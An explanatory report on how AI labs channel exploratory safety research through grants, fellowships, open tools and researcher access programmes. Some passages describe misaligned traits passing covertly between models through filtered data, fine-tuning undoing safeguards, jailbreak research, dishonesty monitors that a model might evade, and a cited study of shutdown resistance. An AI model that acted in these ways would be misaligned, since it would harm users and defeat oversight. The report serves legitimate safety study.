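# Academic Partnerships and Open Tool Releases as Outlets for Exploratory Safety Research at AI Labs

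## What does it mean for a lab to move exploratory safety work outside?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all three employ researchers to make those models safe. Some of their work directly supports a model's release, such as testing beforehand whether the model would help someone plan a cyberattack. Exploratory safety work has uncertain or distant benefits, and no model release depends on it.

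The labs also support safety research by people they do not employ. They pay into grant funds, run fellowships, let academics use their models, and publish research tools that anyone can download. Seeing this support as an outlet for questions that are too slow for a company with a product to ship is an interpretation, and the labs mostly describe it in other terms. A lab can fund plenty of outside research without moving any of its own work outside.

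### Why slow questions do badly inside a company

Suppose a researcher at a lab builds a detector that flags a model's dishonest answers, meaning false answers to questions that the model can otherwise get right. The detector works on the current model, and she wants to know whether it will keep working as models become more capable. She can't test this until the later models exist, so the project needs about three years. In the first year she produces a dataset and a baseline. In the second the company changes its training method, and she spends months rebuilding the dataset. In the third she may learn that the detector has stopped working, which is a useful finding but not something the company can ship.

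Over the same three years, the company releases a string of models, and each one needs people to test it by a fixed date. Her project can lose out even if nobody dislikes it, because her manager only has to decide each time that it can wait six weeks. Her detector also competes with product training for time on the company's chips.

The best recent reporting on whether real companies behave this way covers research in general, not safety research in particular. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a syndicated Financial Times report, drew on ten current and former employees who described OpenAI shifting resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that those working on anything other than language models were often refused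 or given too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected that account, saying that long-term, foundational research still takes the majority of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects started by researchers themselves. Both accounts could be accurate if much of what Chen counts as long-term research is on language models.

In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) also relayed a Wired report that OpenAI's safety teams now answer to a vice-president for research and safety, the second such merger in under two years. Merging teams doesn't necessarily mean cutting their work, and nothing in the report shows that exploratory safety projects are ending.

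In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on improving human feedback, a technique that also makes chatbots more helpful, made up 39% of them. No papers were on multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting, and two were on "safety by design", which includes attempts to prove formally that a system will behave in certain ways. They also examined how each kind of work benefits a company by improving its reputation, helping it meet regulations or making its products more useful. They concluded that multi-agent safety, safety by design and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour) might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists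 or academics paid for them.

Neglect is too simple an explanation for that count. Interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour, often from its internals, accounted for 24% of the papers, so a safety topic can be far from a product and still get a lot of attention in-house. Model organisms were the subject of only one paper in the whole period, but Anthropic now offers outside fellows mentors in that area. This could equally mean that a neglected topic has found an outlet or that Anthropic has come to care more about it. The count also leaves out the companies' unpublished work, which Delaney and colleagues acknowledge as a potentially significant limitation.

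Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, also argues in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* that commercial incentives are often weaker for foundational safety science than for product improvements, especially when the benefits are diffuse or far off. This is ordinary economics, because a company captures only part of the value of a safety result that every competitor can read. Schmidt Sciences does have an interest in the conclusion, though, since it helps justify the organisation's own grants.

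### Four things a lab can send outside

A lab can give outside researchers money, access to its models, its employees' time, and artifacts they can run or build on, such as model weights, trained analysis tools, code or data.

A lab can support outside safety research with money, model access, its researchers' time or artifacts. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a grant fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited outside researchers to apply to try its next frontier models before release. Anthropic pairs the fellows in its safety programme with its own researchers, who mentor them through a full-time project. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models.

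In practice these mix. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the software library that the company released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), so their mentors' time went into a public tool. For Gemma models, the library relied on components that Google DeepMind had trained and published for the first Gemma Scope.

The mix of support matters because a lab can withdraw some kinds much more easily than others. Researchers can keep using a tool they have downloaded, but mentoring and access to unreleased models last only as long as the lab provides them.

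### What an outsider can see

How far an outside researcher can pursue a safety question depends on how much of the model she can see. A language model consists of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns text into more text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma, and run it on their own machines. If a model is closed, like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, the company keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet.

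Someone with black-box access to a closed model can only send it inputs and read its outputs. That is enough to answer many questions. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives examples such as what fraction of a model's answers are correct, or which inputs lead it to produce toxic text. Someone with white-box access can read and change the model's weights and internal activations. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word).

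Most interpretability research starts with a model's activations. In its 2024 announcement of the first *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind explained that early layers might retrieve a fact, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, while later layers may detect something more abstract, such as whether the text is factual. Each activation mixes many such concepts, so researchers can't read them off directly. Gemma Scope's tools are designed to separate them.

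The detector from the invented example shows why the kind of access matters. A black-box version would look for signs of dishonesty in the wording of the model's answers. A white-box version would look for a pattern in the model's activations while it answers. In its post, Anthropic sees promise in the second approach, partly because a capable model might disguise its output but would have more trouble controlling its activations. Anthropic also warns that such monitors may fail on data unlike their training examples. Whether they do is roughly what the researcher in the example wanted three years to find out.

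Suppose she leaves the company and continues to pursue her question outside. OpenAI (2026) announced that its Safety Fellowship would give fellows API credits (prepaid use of its models over the internet) but no access to internal systems. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces. So she would most likely run the white-box version on an open-weight model. The largest model that Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 covers has 27 billion parameters. She could study it carefully, and no release date would interrupt her because she would have the weights on her own disk. But her original question was about the lab's most capable models, and she would still need some reason to think the answer applies to them.

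### Three claims that are easy to run together

To call outside research an outlet for a lab's exploratory work is to make three claims at once:

1. The lab supports the research.
2. The research is exploratory.
3. Without the outside arrangement, the lab would have dropped the research.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, which gets harder to find further down the list. People often establish only that a lab supports outside research, then talk as if the other claims followed.

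A lab can easily show that it supports outside work. Recipients can confirm payments, as UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* does for OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to a £27 million fund. Anyone can check that a tool is available by downloading it.

Whether research is exploratory depends largely on whether any release relies on it. Among the 60 projects that UK AISI selected, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris lead one that uses the mathematics of incentives and information to align AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, to try to make training results more predictable. A product launch seems very unlikely to depend on either project.

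Anthropic's fellowship is more mixed, and no single label fits all its projects. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's refusals, and Anthropic describes the result as a key component of its safeguards for deployed models. Research that a deployment depends on isn't exploratory, even if it looked open-ended at the start. Work by other fellows looks much more like exploration. They found that a model with a preference for owls can pass it on to a second model through training data consisting only of number sequences, provided that both models share the same base model.

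An announcement cannot establish that a lab would otherwise have dropped the work, because that claim is about something that did not happen. Good evidence would be a record showing that the lab refused or ended a project and then helped others pursue the same question elsewhere. Testimony from researchers who had tried to pursue the question inside the lab would also count, especially if they could say what they asked for and what they got. The evidence would need to distinguish work that the lab stopped from work that it never started or would have done anyway, but more slowly.

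The labs have published only hints of an answer, and the hints differ. In its *Recommendations*, Anthropic writes that it would like to see progress in many of the listed directions but lacks the capacity to invest in them. This is a fairly plain admission that useful safety work goes undone inside the company. But Anthropic also makes clear that it isn't supporting the work on the list, so it has left these questions for others to find and fund.

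With the fellowship it is the other way round. Support is generous, but the projects begin as ideas that Anthropic's own mentors pitch, on what Anthropic calls some of its "highest priority AI safety research questions". A lab would presumably drop those last. (A company can rate a question highly and still be short of people to work on it, so this doesn't rule out that some of the projects would have lapsed.)

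Outsiders had proposed the projects that OpenAI's grant helped fund, and experts had reviewed them, before OpenAI contributed. OpenAI said that its contribution did not influence the selection and only let the fund pay for more of the projects already vetted. The grant is therefore good evidence that OpenAI supported exploratory research, but little evidence that it had been doing this research itself and gave it up.

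### The reasons the labs give

When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it wrote that earlier collaborations had shown it could "speed up progress towards our AI safety priorities" by backing newcomers to the field. The priorities are Anthropic's, and the fellowship adds people to work on them. Anthropic also wanted more safety researchers and a wider range of perspectives. It gave a more outward-looking reason for the circuit-tracing library, which it hoped would make it easier for the broader community to study what goes on inside language models.

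Google DeepMind consistently refers to the research community when describing Gemma Scope. It hoped the first release would speed up the field's work and make Gemma 2 the best family of models for open interpretability research. The second goal also benefits Google, since researchers who build on Gemma get used to Google's models. With the 2025 release, Google DeepMind again said it aimed to help safety researchers "push the field forward".

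OpenAI presented its fellowship as a way to support independent research and develop new talent. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, noted that the company did not explain how the findings would enter its product decisions. Fellows might welcome that distance from product decisions, but it also means that OpenAI has made no public promise to use their findings.

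None of these announcements describes outside research as a way to protect slow work from release schedules, though OpenAI's announcement of its grant to The Alignment Project comes closest. OpenAI says its internal alignment work concentrates on methods that keep pace with growing capabilities, and it believes responsible development requires much of that work to be tightly integrated with building and deploying models. Independent teams, by contrast, can explore conceptual and blue-sky ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap".

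This is close to the division of labour that the outlet reading predicts, but OpenAI gives different reasons for it. OpenAI argues that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, and that the field needs research that would still matter if today's dominant methods turned out not to scale. That is an argument for diversifying research, and a lab could make it sincerely while continuing all of its own slow projects.

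## How do university collaborations, grants and fellowships work?

### Joint papers

A lab and a university can work together without a formal programme. Two researchers, one at each place, choose a question they both care about and agree to write a paper on it. Each employer keeps paying its own researcher, and the work lasts as long as both have time for it.

Some of Anthropic's outside work began in roughly this way. When Anthropic announced its fellowship in 2024, it said its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the past year. In one of them, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, language models argued opposite sides of a question to help a less informed judge find the right answer. Probably no product launch depended on that result. Anthropic describes its collaborators as technical people hoping to move into AI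 safety, so a joint paper of this kind doesn't always involve a university.

Some academics hold a second post at a company, and their papers list both affiliations. A professor who works part-time at a lab may get to see unreleased models that her university colleagues can't, but she will usually have to accept the lab's confidentiality rules. Waters reports that Google and its DeepMind unit also place student researchers on their teams for several months to work on a broad range of topics, including safety.

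The rules of each author's employer determine who owns the results of a joint paper and who has to approve it. In practice, the lab can probably delay a paper its own employee co-wrote, but it would have much more trouble stopping the academic from studying the same question again on an open-weight model.

### Grants to university groups

With a grant, the lab pays and the university group does the work. OpenAI ran a well-known grant programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which has since ended. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on keeping AI systems safe once they surpass humans. The usual training method relies on people judging a model's answers, and OpenAI worried that people wouldn't be able to judge a million lines of very complicated code.

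Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could ask OpenAI for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year award of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants wrote their own proposals, but OpenAI suggested directions, including whether a weak supervisor can train a much stronger model and whether interpretability could produce an "AI lie detector".

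The university is a party to a grant like this. In *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) told its academics that a central research grants team would manage and submit their applications, and set an internal deadline nine days before OpenAI's. It said the project grants would last one to two years. Such a team can also negotiate ownership and publication terms before work starts. OpenAI's announcement set no public rules on either.

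One award went to a group in Oxford's engineering department, which put the acceptance rate below 2%. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), the money would fund the doctoral student Constantin Venhoff, whose research agenda formed the core of the proposal. He planned to use interpretability to study the internal reasoning of language models, supervised by Philip Torr and Christian Schroeder de Witt. The University of Virginia's *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant to Inform Next-Generation AI Systems* names another recipient, Yu Meng, an assistant professor of computer science. Both notices date from the start of the work, so they don't show what the funding produced.

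It is also unclear how much of the $10 million came from OpenAI, whose announcement doesn't give the split. A commenter under the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* claimed that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture.

OpenAI presented the grants as part of its own Superalignment project, whose staff were already working on the same problems. The grants added outsiders to an agenda that the company was pursuing in-house, so they probably didn't begin as an outlet for work it didn't want to do itself. OpenAI later dissolved its superalignment team, according to a New Yorker report recounted in The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Two contributors to the grants announcement, Jan Leike and Collin Burns, have since appeared on Anthropic's list of potential fellowship mentors.

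OpenAI's larger university programme, NextGenAI, supports research that uses AI as a tool, so a chemist with no interest in safety could presumably qualify. OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research* describes it as a consortium whose 15 founding academic partners include Harvard, Oxford and MIT. OpenAI promised it $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to its models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* offers another $1 million, plus up to $1 million in API credits, for policy proposals rather than technical safety work. Neither sum belongs in a total of what labs spend on safety at universities.

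The AI Safety Fund pays university groups for safety research. In *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several frontier labs, lists awards chosen from over 100 proposals. Morgan State University will compare how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools, and the University of Illinois will evaluate the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer. Both projects are fairly close to the tests that labs run before a release.

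The fund's award to the University of Toronto looks more exploratory. It covers how sanctions, roughly the ways agents punish one another for breaking rules, might regulate a system of many language models. Industry-backed money is therefore reaching multi-agent safety, where Delaney and colleagues had found no papers from the labs. But there is no sign that any of the labs had such a project of its own, so the award isn't an example of a lab moving its work outside.

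### Fellowships with lab mentors

Unlike a university partnership, a fellowship is an arrangement between a company's programme and one person, so no university has to sign anything. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a doctorate, earlier machine-learning experience or published papers. However, a fellow has no professor whose group will still exist after the funding ends, and no contracts office to negotiate about publication on her behalf.

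Anthropic planned its pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, who would work full-time for six months without becoming employees. It wanted each fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a safety paper. The programme has since grown a great deal, and the term is now four months, with a possible extension. Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025 but doesn't give the size of each cohort. The 2026 intakes included May and July, and applications are open for January 2027.

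Fellows in the United States get $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, that is roughly $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 for computing. Anthropic offers workspaces in Berkeley and London but sponsors no visas, so fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Constellation, an organisation in Berkeley, handles recruitment and runs the workspace there.

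Fellows choose from a list of mentors' ideas that Anthropic's staff wrote, then have some freedom to shape the project. Venhoff, at Oxford, by contrast, brought his own agenda and needed a funder to support it.

Anthropic's figures for how many fellows publish research vary. An early 2026 version of its terms stated that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. A later copy, the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, attributes the same figure to one earlier cohort. Anthropic's current announcement says that over 65% of all fellows have published work. The lower figure could reflect weaker results in the bigger cohorts, or recent fellows may not have had time to publish, and the totals are not enough to tell which. Over 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic full-time, so the programme is also a hiring route.

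Anthropic's fellowships also now extend beyond safety. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* lists separate tracks in security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), and economics and policy. Anthropic has added fellowships for scientists and philosophers who work on improving Claude's reasoning. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that datasets from a pilot of more than 20 science fellows already inform Claude's training. These fellowships pay between $100,000 and $167,000 for four months, well above the safety stipend, but Anthropic asks for a doctorate or similar experience. A rising number of fellows is therefore poor evidence that a lab is supporting more exploratory safety work.

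OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is newer than Anthropic's and looks very similar. Its first cohort has only just begun and runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports a stipend of $3,850 a week, the same as Anthropic's, and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows can also use a workspace at Constellation in Berkeley. OpenAI provides mentors but no access to its internal systems, and expects a substantial output such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. It lists priority areas, from ethics to the oversight of AI agents, but does not specify whether the fellow or the mentor makes the final decisions about a project.

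Neither company states in its announcement who owns a fellow's results or whether anyone must approve a paper before publication. Anthropic aims for fellows to produce public output, and many have. But that aim doesn't by itself give fellows a right to publish, and a fellow with an awkward result would want to know whether she had one.

A lab can also provide mentors for a fellowship that another organisation runs. MATS, a nonprofit, offers ten weeks of research with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, and gives fellows $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. Constellation's Astra Fellowship lasts five months. In these programmes, the lab may contribute little more than part of an employee's time.

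### One project from question to journal

The best-known product of Anthropic's fellowship is probably the owl study, *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), named after the effect it describes. It concerns distillation, a common industrial practice in which companies train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has an unwanted behavior, the obvious precaution is to delete every example of it from the student's training data. *Subliminal Learning* tested whether that precaution works.

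The researchers turned a model into a teacher, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any completion that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Then they asked this student model about its favourite animal.

The student had picked up the teacher's preference for owls. With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the published paper. Students whose teacher had no favourite did so 12% of the time. The team also tested a teacher that they had made misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers. Its students gave harmful answers too, even after the team had removed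 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data.

To check whether the filter had missed something, Cloud and colleagues inspected many examples by hand and asked language models to find the trait in the data. Neither method detected it reliably. They then tried teachers and students built on different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If the numbers had carried a hidden meaning about owls, the Qwen student would probably have picked up at least some of it, so the signal seems to lie in patterns specific to one model.

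The team also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. In a simple case, let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small vector d, and let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jd. A training step that shrinks the squared gap between the two sets of outputs moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of that direction with d is ‖Jd‖², which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about. The argument covers only a single small step and doesn't establish how strong the trait will be after a whole training run.

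Eight people wrote the paper. Alex Cloud and Minh Le, the joint first authors, listed the Anthropic Fellows Program as their affiliation, and only Samuel Marks listed Anthropic itself. James Chua and Jan Betley were at Truthful AI, a research group, and Owain Evans was at both Truthful AI and UC Berkeley. Anna Sztyber-Betley was at Warsaw University of Technology and Jacob Hilton at the Alignment Research Center. The main experiments used a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The work didn't require a job at a frontier lab, though the money and mentoring surely helped.

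Anthropic had planned to start its first cohort in mid-March 2025, and the team released the study about four months later, on 22 July. Nature published it in April 2026. By then a four-month fellowship would have been long over, and Cloud was a researcher at Anthropic, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

The authors acknowledged that favourite animals are simplistic traits and that they didn't know how the transmission works. Other groups took up the question of how it works. Nief, Fu and colleagues at the University of Chicago argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect depends on LoRA, a popular shortcut for fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction, making the new matrix W₀ + (α/r)BA. B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r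 limits how complicated it can be.

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen student models on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The original Qwen model answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time. Students did so 50.4% of the time at rank 32 but only 22% at rank 256, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model sees before a conversation. The rank-32 students had trained with Qwen's usual system prompt, and their figure dropped to 12.9% when the researchers left it blank during testing. For the cat and eagle students, applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt recovered most of the effect.

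This seriously qualifies the original result but doesn't refute it. The Chicago group also found the effect with more animals than Cloud and colleagues had found on open-weight models. The original study's strongest numbers came from GPT-4.1, a closed model. The Chicago group couldn't check those experiments in the same way because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The rule about a shared base model has weakened too. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Draganov and colleagues found that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide enough range of subjects. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which the trait was still transmitted after the data was faithfully paraphrased, and even when the text contradicted the trait. Four months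 were enough to discover the effect and describe it well, but more than a year later researchers are still working out when it happens.

### Which arrangement can hold a question for years?

Most programs that AI labs offer are much shorter than a doctorate, which usually takes three or four years in Britain and often five or more in the United States.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the question | Length |
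|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper | Each author's employer | The authors | No fixed term |
| Anthropic Fellows Program (safety) | Anthropic | The fellow, from mentors' ideas | 4 months, sometimes extended |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | OpenAI sets priority areas | Just under 5 months |
| Superalignment student award | OpenAI and Schmidt | The student, near OpenAI's suggested directions | 1 year |
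| Superalignment project grant | OpenAI and Schmidt | The applicant, near OpenAI's suggested directions | 1 to 2 years |

An Anthropic fellow gets nearly as much money in four months as OpenAI's student award provided for a year. Short, concentrated funding suits someone who has a specific question and needs a lot of computing quickly, but it does little for someone who has to wait for the next generation of models.

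A fellow could start work on the three-year dishonesty detector, and in four months she might produce a dataset and a first test. She could publish those results, which would give her a good reason to stop. The interesting part of her question, whether the detector still works on later models, could not be answered until long after her stipend ended. She would know this when choosing a project, and anyone who needs a paper in four months will tend to pick a question they can answer in that time.

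A long question could still survive as a chain of short projects. The mentor stays when the fellow leaves, and could propose the next part of the problem to the next cohort. A fellow who joins the lab's staff might also continue the work there. The subliminal learning research has continued through other groups without anyone planning it. But someone has to decide every few months that the question deserves another person, which is the same kind of repeated decision that put the detector at risk inside the company.

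A grant to a university group does better, mainly because the university provides support beyond the grant. Even two years of OpenAI's money would probably not cover all of Venhoff's doctorate, but he planned to pursue the agenda for his degree, and his supervisors had an interest in his finishing it. If the grant runs out before he finishes, the department can look for other funds.

The longer commitments come from funders that don't sell AI models. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, recommended $500,000 over four years to Princeton so that two graduate students could explore moving from optimisation algorithms to AI alignment. At Harvard, the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, supports doctoral students through their fourth year, according to Harvard's *Kempner Institute announces recipients of 2025 Graduate Fellowships*. Its research fellows set their own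 agenda for up to three years, according to Harvard's *Announcing 2025 Kempner Institute Research Fellows*. The institute isn't a safety programme and doesn't require anyone to work on alignment, but a fellow could spend three years studying whether her detector keeps working, without seeking permission partway through.

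## What do researcher access programs give, and what do they withhold?

A fellow with three free years would still need a model to run her detector on. To study the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, she can ask the companies for free credits to query them.

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* offers up to $1,000 in API credits for research on responsible deployment, AI risks and the effects of AI on society. The credits work with any model OpenAI makes publicly available and expire after 12 months. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need an active post at a university or other research organisation, though nonprofits that do research can also apply. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credits, so someone who just misses a review could wait about four months. Researchers who move to another university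 can't take their credits with them.

Recipients can publish what they find. Under its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes papers about its models, including their weaknesses, and doesn't ask to see them first. It reserves the right to take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a paper concerns security or misuse, but doesn't say what those actions might be.

The rules on testing are less clear. OpenAI lists misuse among the topics it wants people to study, and asks what kinds of red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) would help. But grant holders must still follow OpenAI's *Usage policies*. A copy hosted by the software company Databricks prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". A researcher might reasonably think that OpenAI had solicited her tests by funding them. The programme's terms don't clarify this,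 and only tell researchers to appeal if they believe OpenAI has suspended them by mistake.

Anthropic's programme covers a narrower range of subjects. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), successful applicants normally get $1,000 in credits to study safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. Anthropic evaluates applications on the first Monday of each month. It receives thousands a month, replies only to the people it accepts and gives no reasons for rejections. The credits cover its standard models. Anthropic reserves nonpublic and experimental models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships" separate from the programme.

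Anthropic says participants get no exemption from its usage policy, and its enforcement team acts when an organisation's prompts break the rules too often. This is a problem for jailbreak researchers, whose experiments consist largely of prompts the policy forbids. They can apply to a bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws. An Anthropic employee can also seek an internal exemption for a researcher they already collaborate closely with, so researchers' freedom to run these experiments depends partly on whom they know at the company.

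Selecting researchers by topic particularly disadvantages exploratory work. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that developers who choose outside researchers by priority area may miss unforeseen contributions. Anthropic reduces this problem by letting anyone in a supported country buy credits, whatever their research topic.

Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have a dedicated safety programme of this kind. The nearest equivalent is Google's Gemini Academic Program. It offers academics credits and higher rate limits, which let them send queries faster, according to Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. Its interests include safety evaluations, robotics, neglected diseases and many other topics. Google doesn't specify the amount of credit, and it grants and removes access at its own discretion.

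All three programmes mainly make existing access cheaper. A researcher with a credit card could query the same models without applying.

### What $1,000 buys

Companies charge for models by the token, with one price for the text a user sends in and a higher one for the text the model writes. The number of runs a researcher can afford is

N = C / (I × p + O × q)

where C is the value of her credits, I and O are the input and output tokens in each run, and p and q are the prices per token. A price guide from the vendor Yotta Labs (2026), updated on 7 October, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The smaller GPT-6 Sol costs $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna $0.10 and $0.50.

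Suppose a researcher asks short factual questions to see how often a model answers dishonestly. Each run uses 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, including any reasoning before the answer. A run on Astra costs one and a half cents.

Now suppose she wants to know whether an agent becomes dishonest during a long task. The agent takes 100 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, half of them written by the model. The model processes the whole transcript again at every step, so the input totals 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million tokens. One run on Astra costs $53.

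| Study | Runs on Astra | Runs on Sol | Runs on Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 66,666 | 333,333 | About 6.7 million |
| 100-step agent | 18 | 94 | 1,886 |

With only eighteen runs, she has about a 40% chance of never seeing the agent behave dishonestly if it does so in 5% of runs (0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40).

The calculation leaves out OpenAI's discount for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed. For the GPT-5.6 models, cached input cost a tenth of the normal rate, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's forum. If Astra has the same discount and the cache works perfectly, a run costs $8.45 and she can afford 118 runs. That would be enough to catch a problem that occurs in 5% of runs almost every time, but not to compare many versions of the task.

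Published studies can be much larger. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a paper from Palisade Research, reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. To repeat that with a $1,000 grant, a researcher would have to spend less than a cent per trial. An Anthropic fellow gets about fifteen times that grant for computing every month.

OpenAI has made a far bigger offer to academics in other fields. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reported that in July 2026 the company announced free access to its advanced models for 100,000 researchers through 2027. Each researcher gets roughly the same access as a ChatGPT Pro account for a year, which would cost $2,400 at $200 a month, and can invite four collaborators.

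The offer is for people who want to use AI in biology, physics, mathematics and similar fields. Computer scientists can also take part, so some safety researchers may qualify. But a chat account is poorly suited to studying a model, since experiments usually require thousands of prompts sent under controlled settings. Axios also pointed out that the programme excludes the weights and training data, which many people who study AI have asked for. Counting the programme as support for safety research would be a mistake.

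### What each depth of access lets a researcher ask

More credits would let her repeat an experiment more often, but some experiments are impossible at any price when the company returns only text.

*Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines how much access outside researchers need to study models that companies keep behind an interface. Under structured access, a company gives researchers enough access to do their work without giving them a copy of the model. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* had presented this approach as a middle way between publishing a model and withholding it.

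*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which techniques each kind of access permits. The paper is about audits, but researchers use the same techniques. Its main argument is that someone who sees only outputs can show that a failure exists by finding an example, but can hardly ever rule one out, because nobody can try every input.

For the researcher with the dishonesty detector, the differences look roughly like this:

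| Access | A question she could then study |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often does the model give false answers to questions it can get right? |
| Token probabilities | How likely is a false answer that it almost never gives? |
| Fine-tuning | Does a little extra training bring back dishonesty that safety training had suppressed? |
| Activations | Do the model's internals differ when its answer is false? |
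| Training data | Had the model already seen the test questions? |

Token probabilities are the numbers that a model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose it gives a certain one-token answer once in 10,000 tries. If she can only sample outputs, she needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer even once. With token probabilities she can read the figure from a single query, and for a longer answer she can multiply the probabilities of its successive tokens. (This is harder with a model that reasons first, because the probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning.)

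Fine-tuning matters because safety training can hide an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safeguards by training it on a small number of harmful examples. The owl study used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API and refers people to a preview on Amazon's cloud service.

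With activations, a researcher can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a chosen property in them. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor might worry that a model will give conservatives and liberals different answers. She could compare thousands of answers, find no difference, and still have missed a prompt that produces one. If no classifier could identify from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, she would have much better evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. She still wouldn't have proof, since the model might store the information in a form that her classifiers can't detect.

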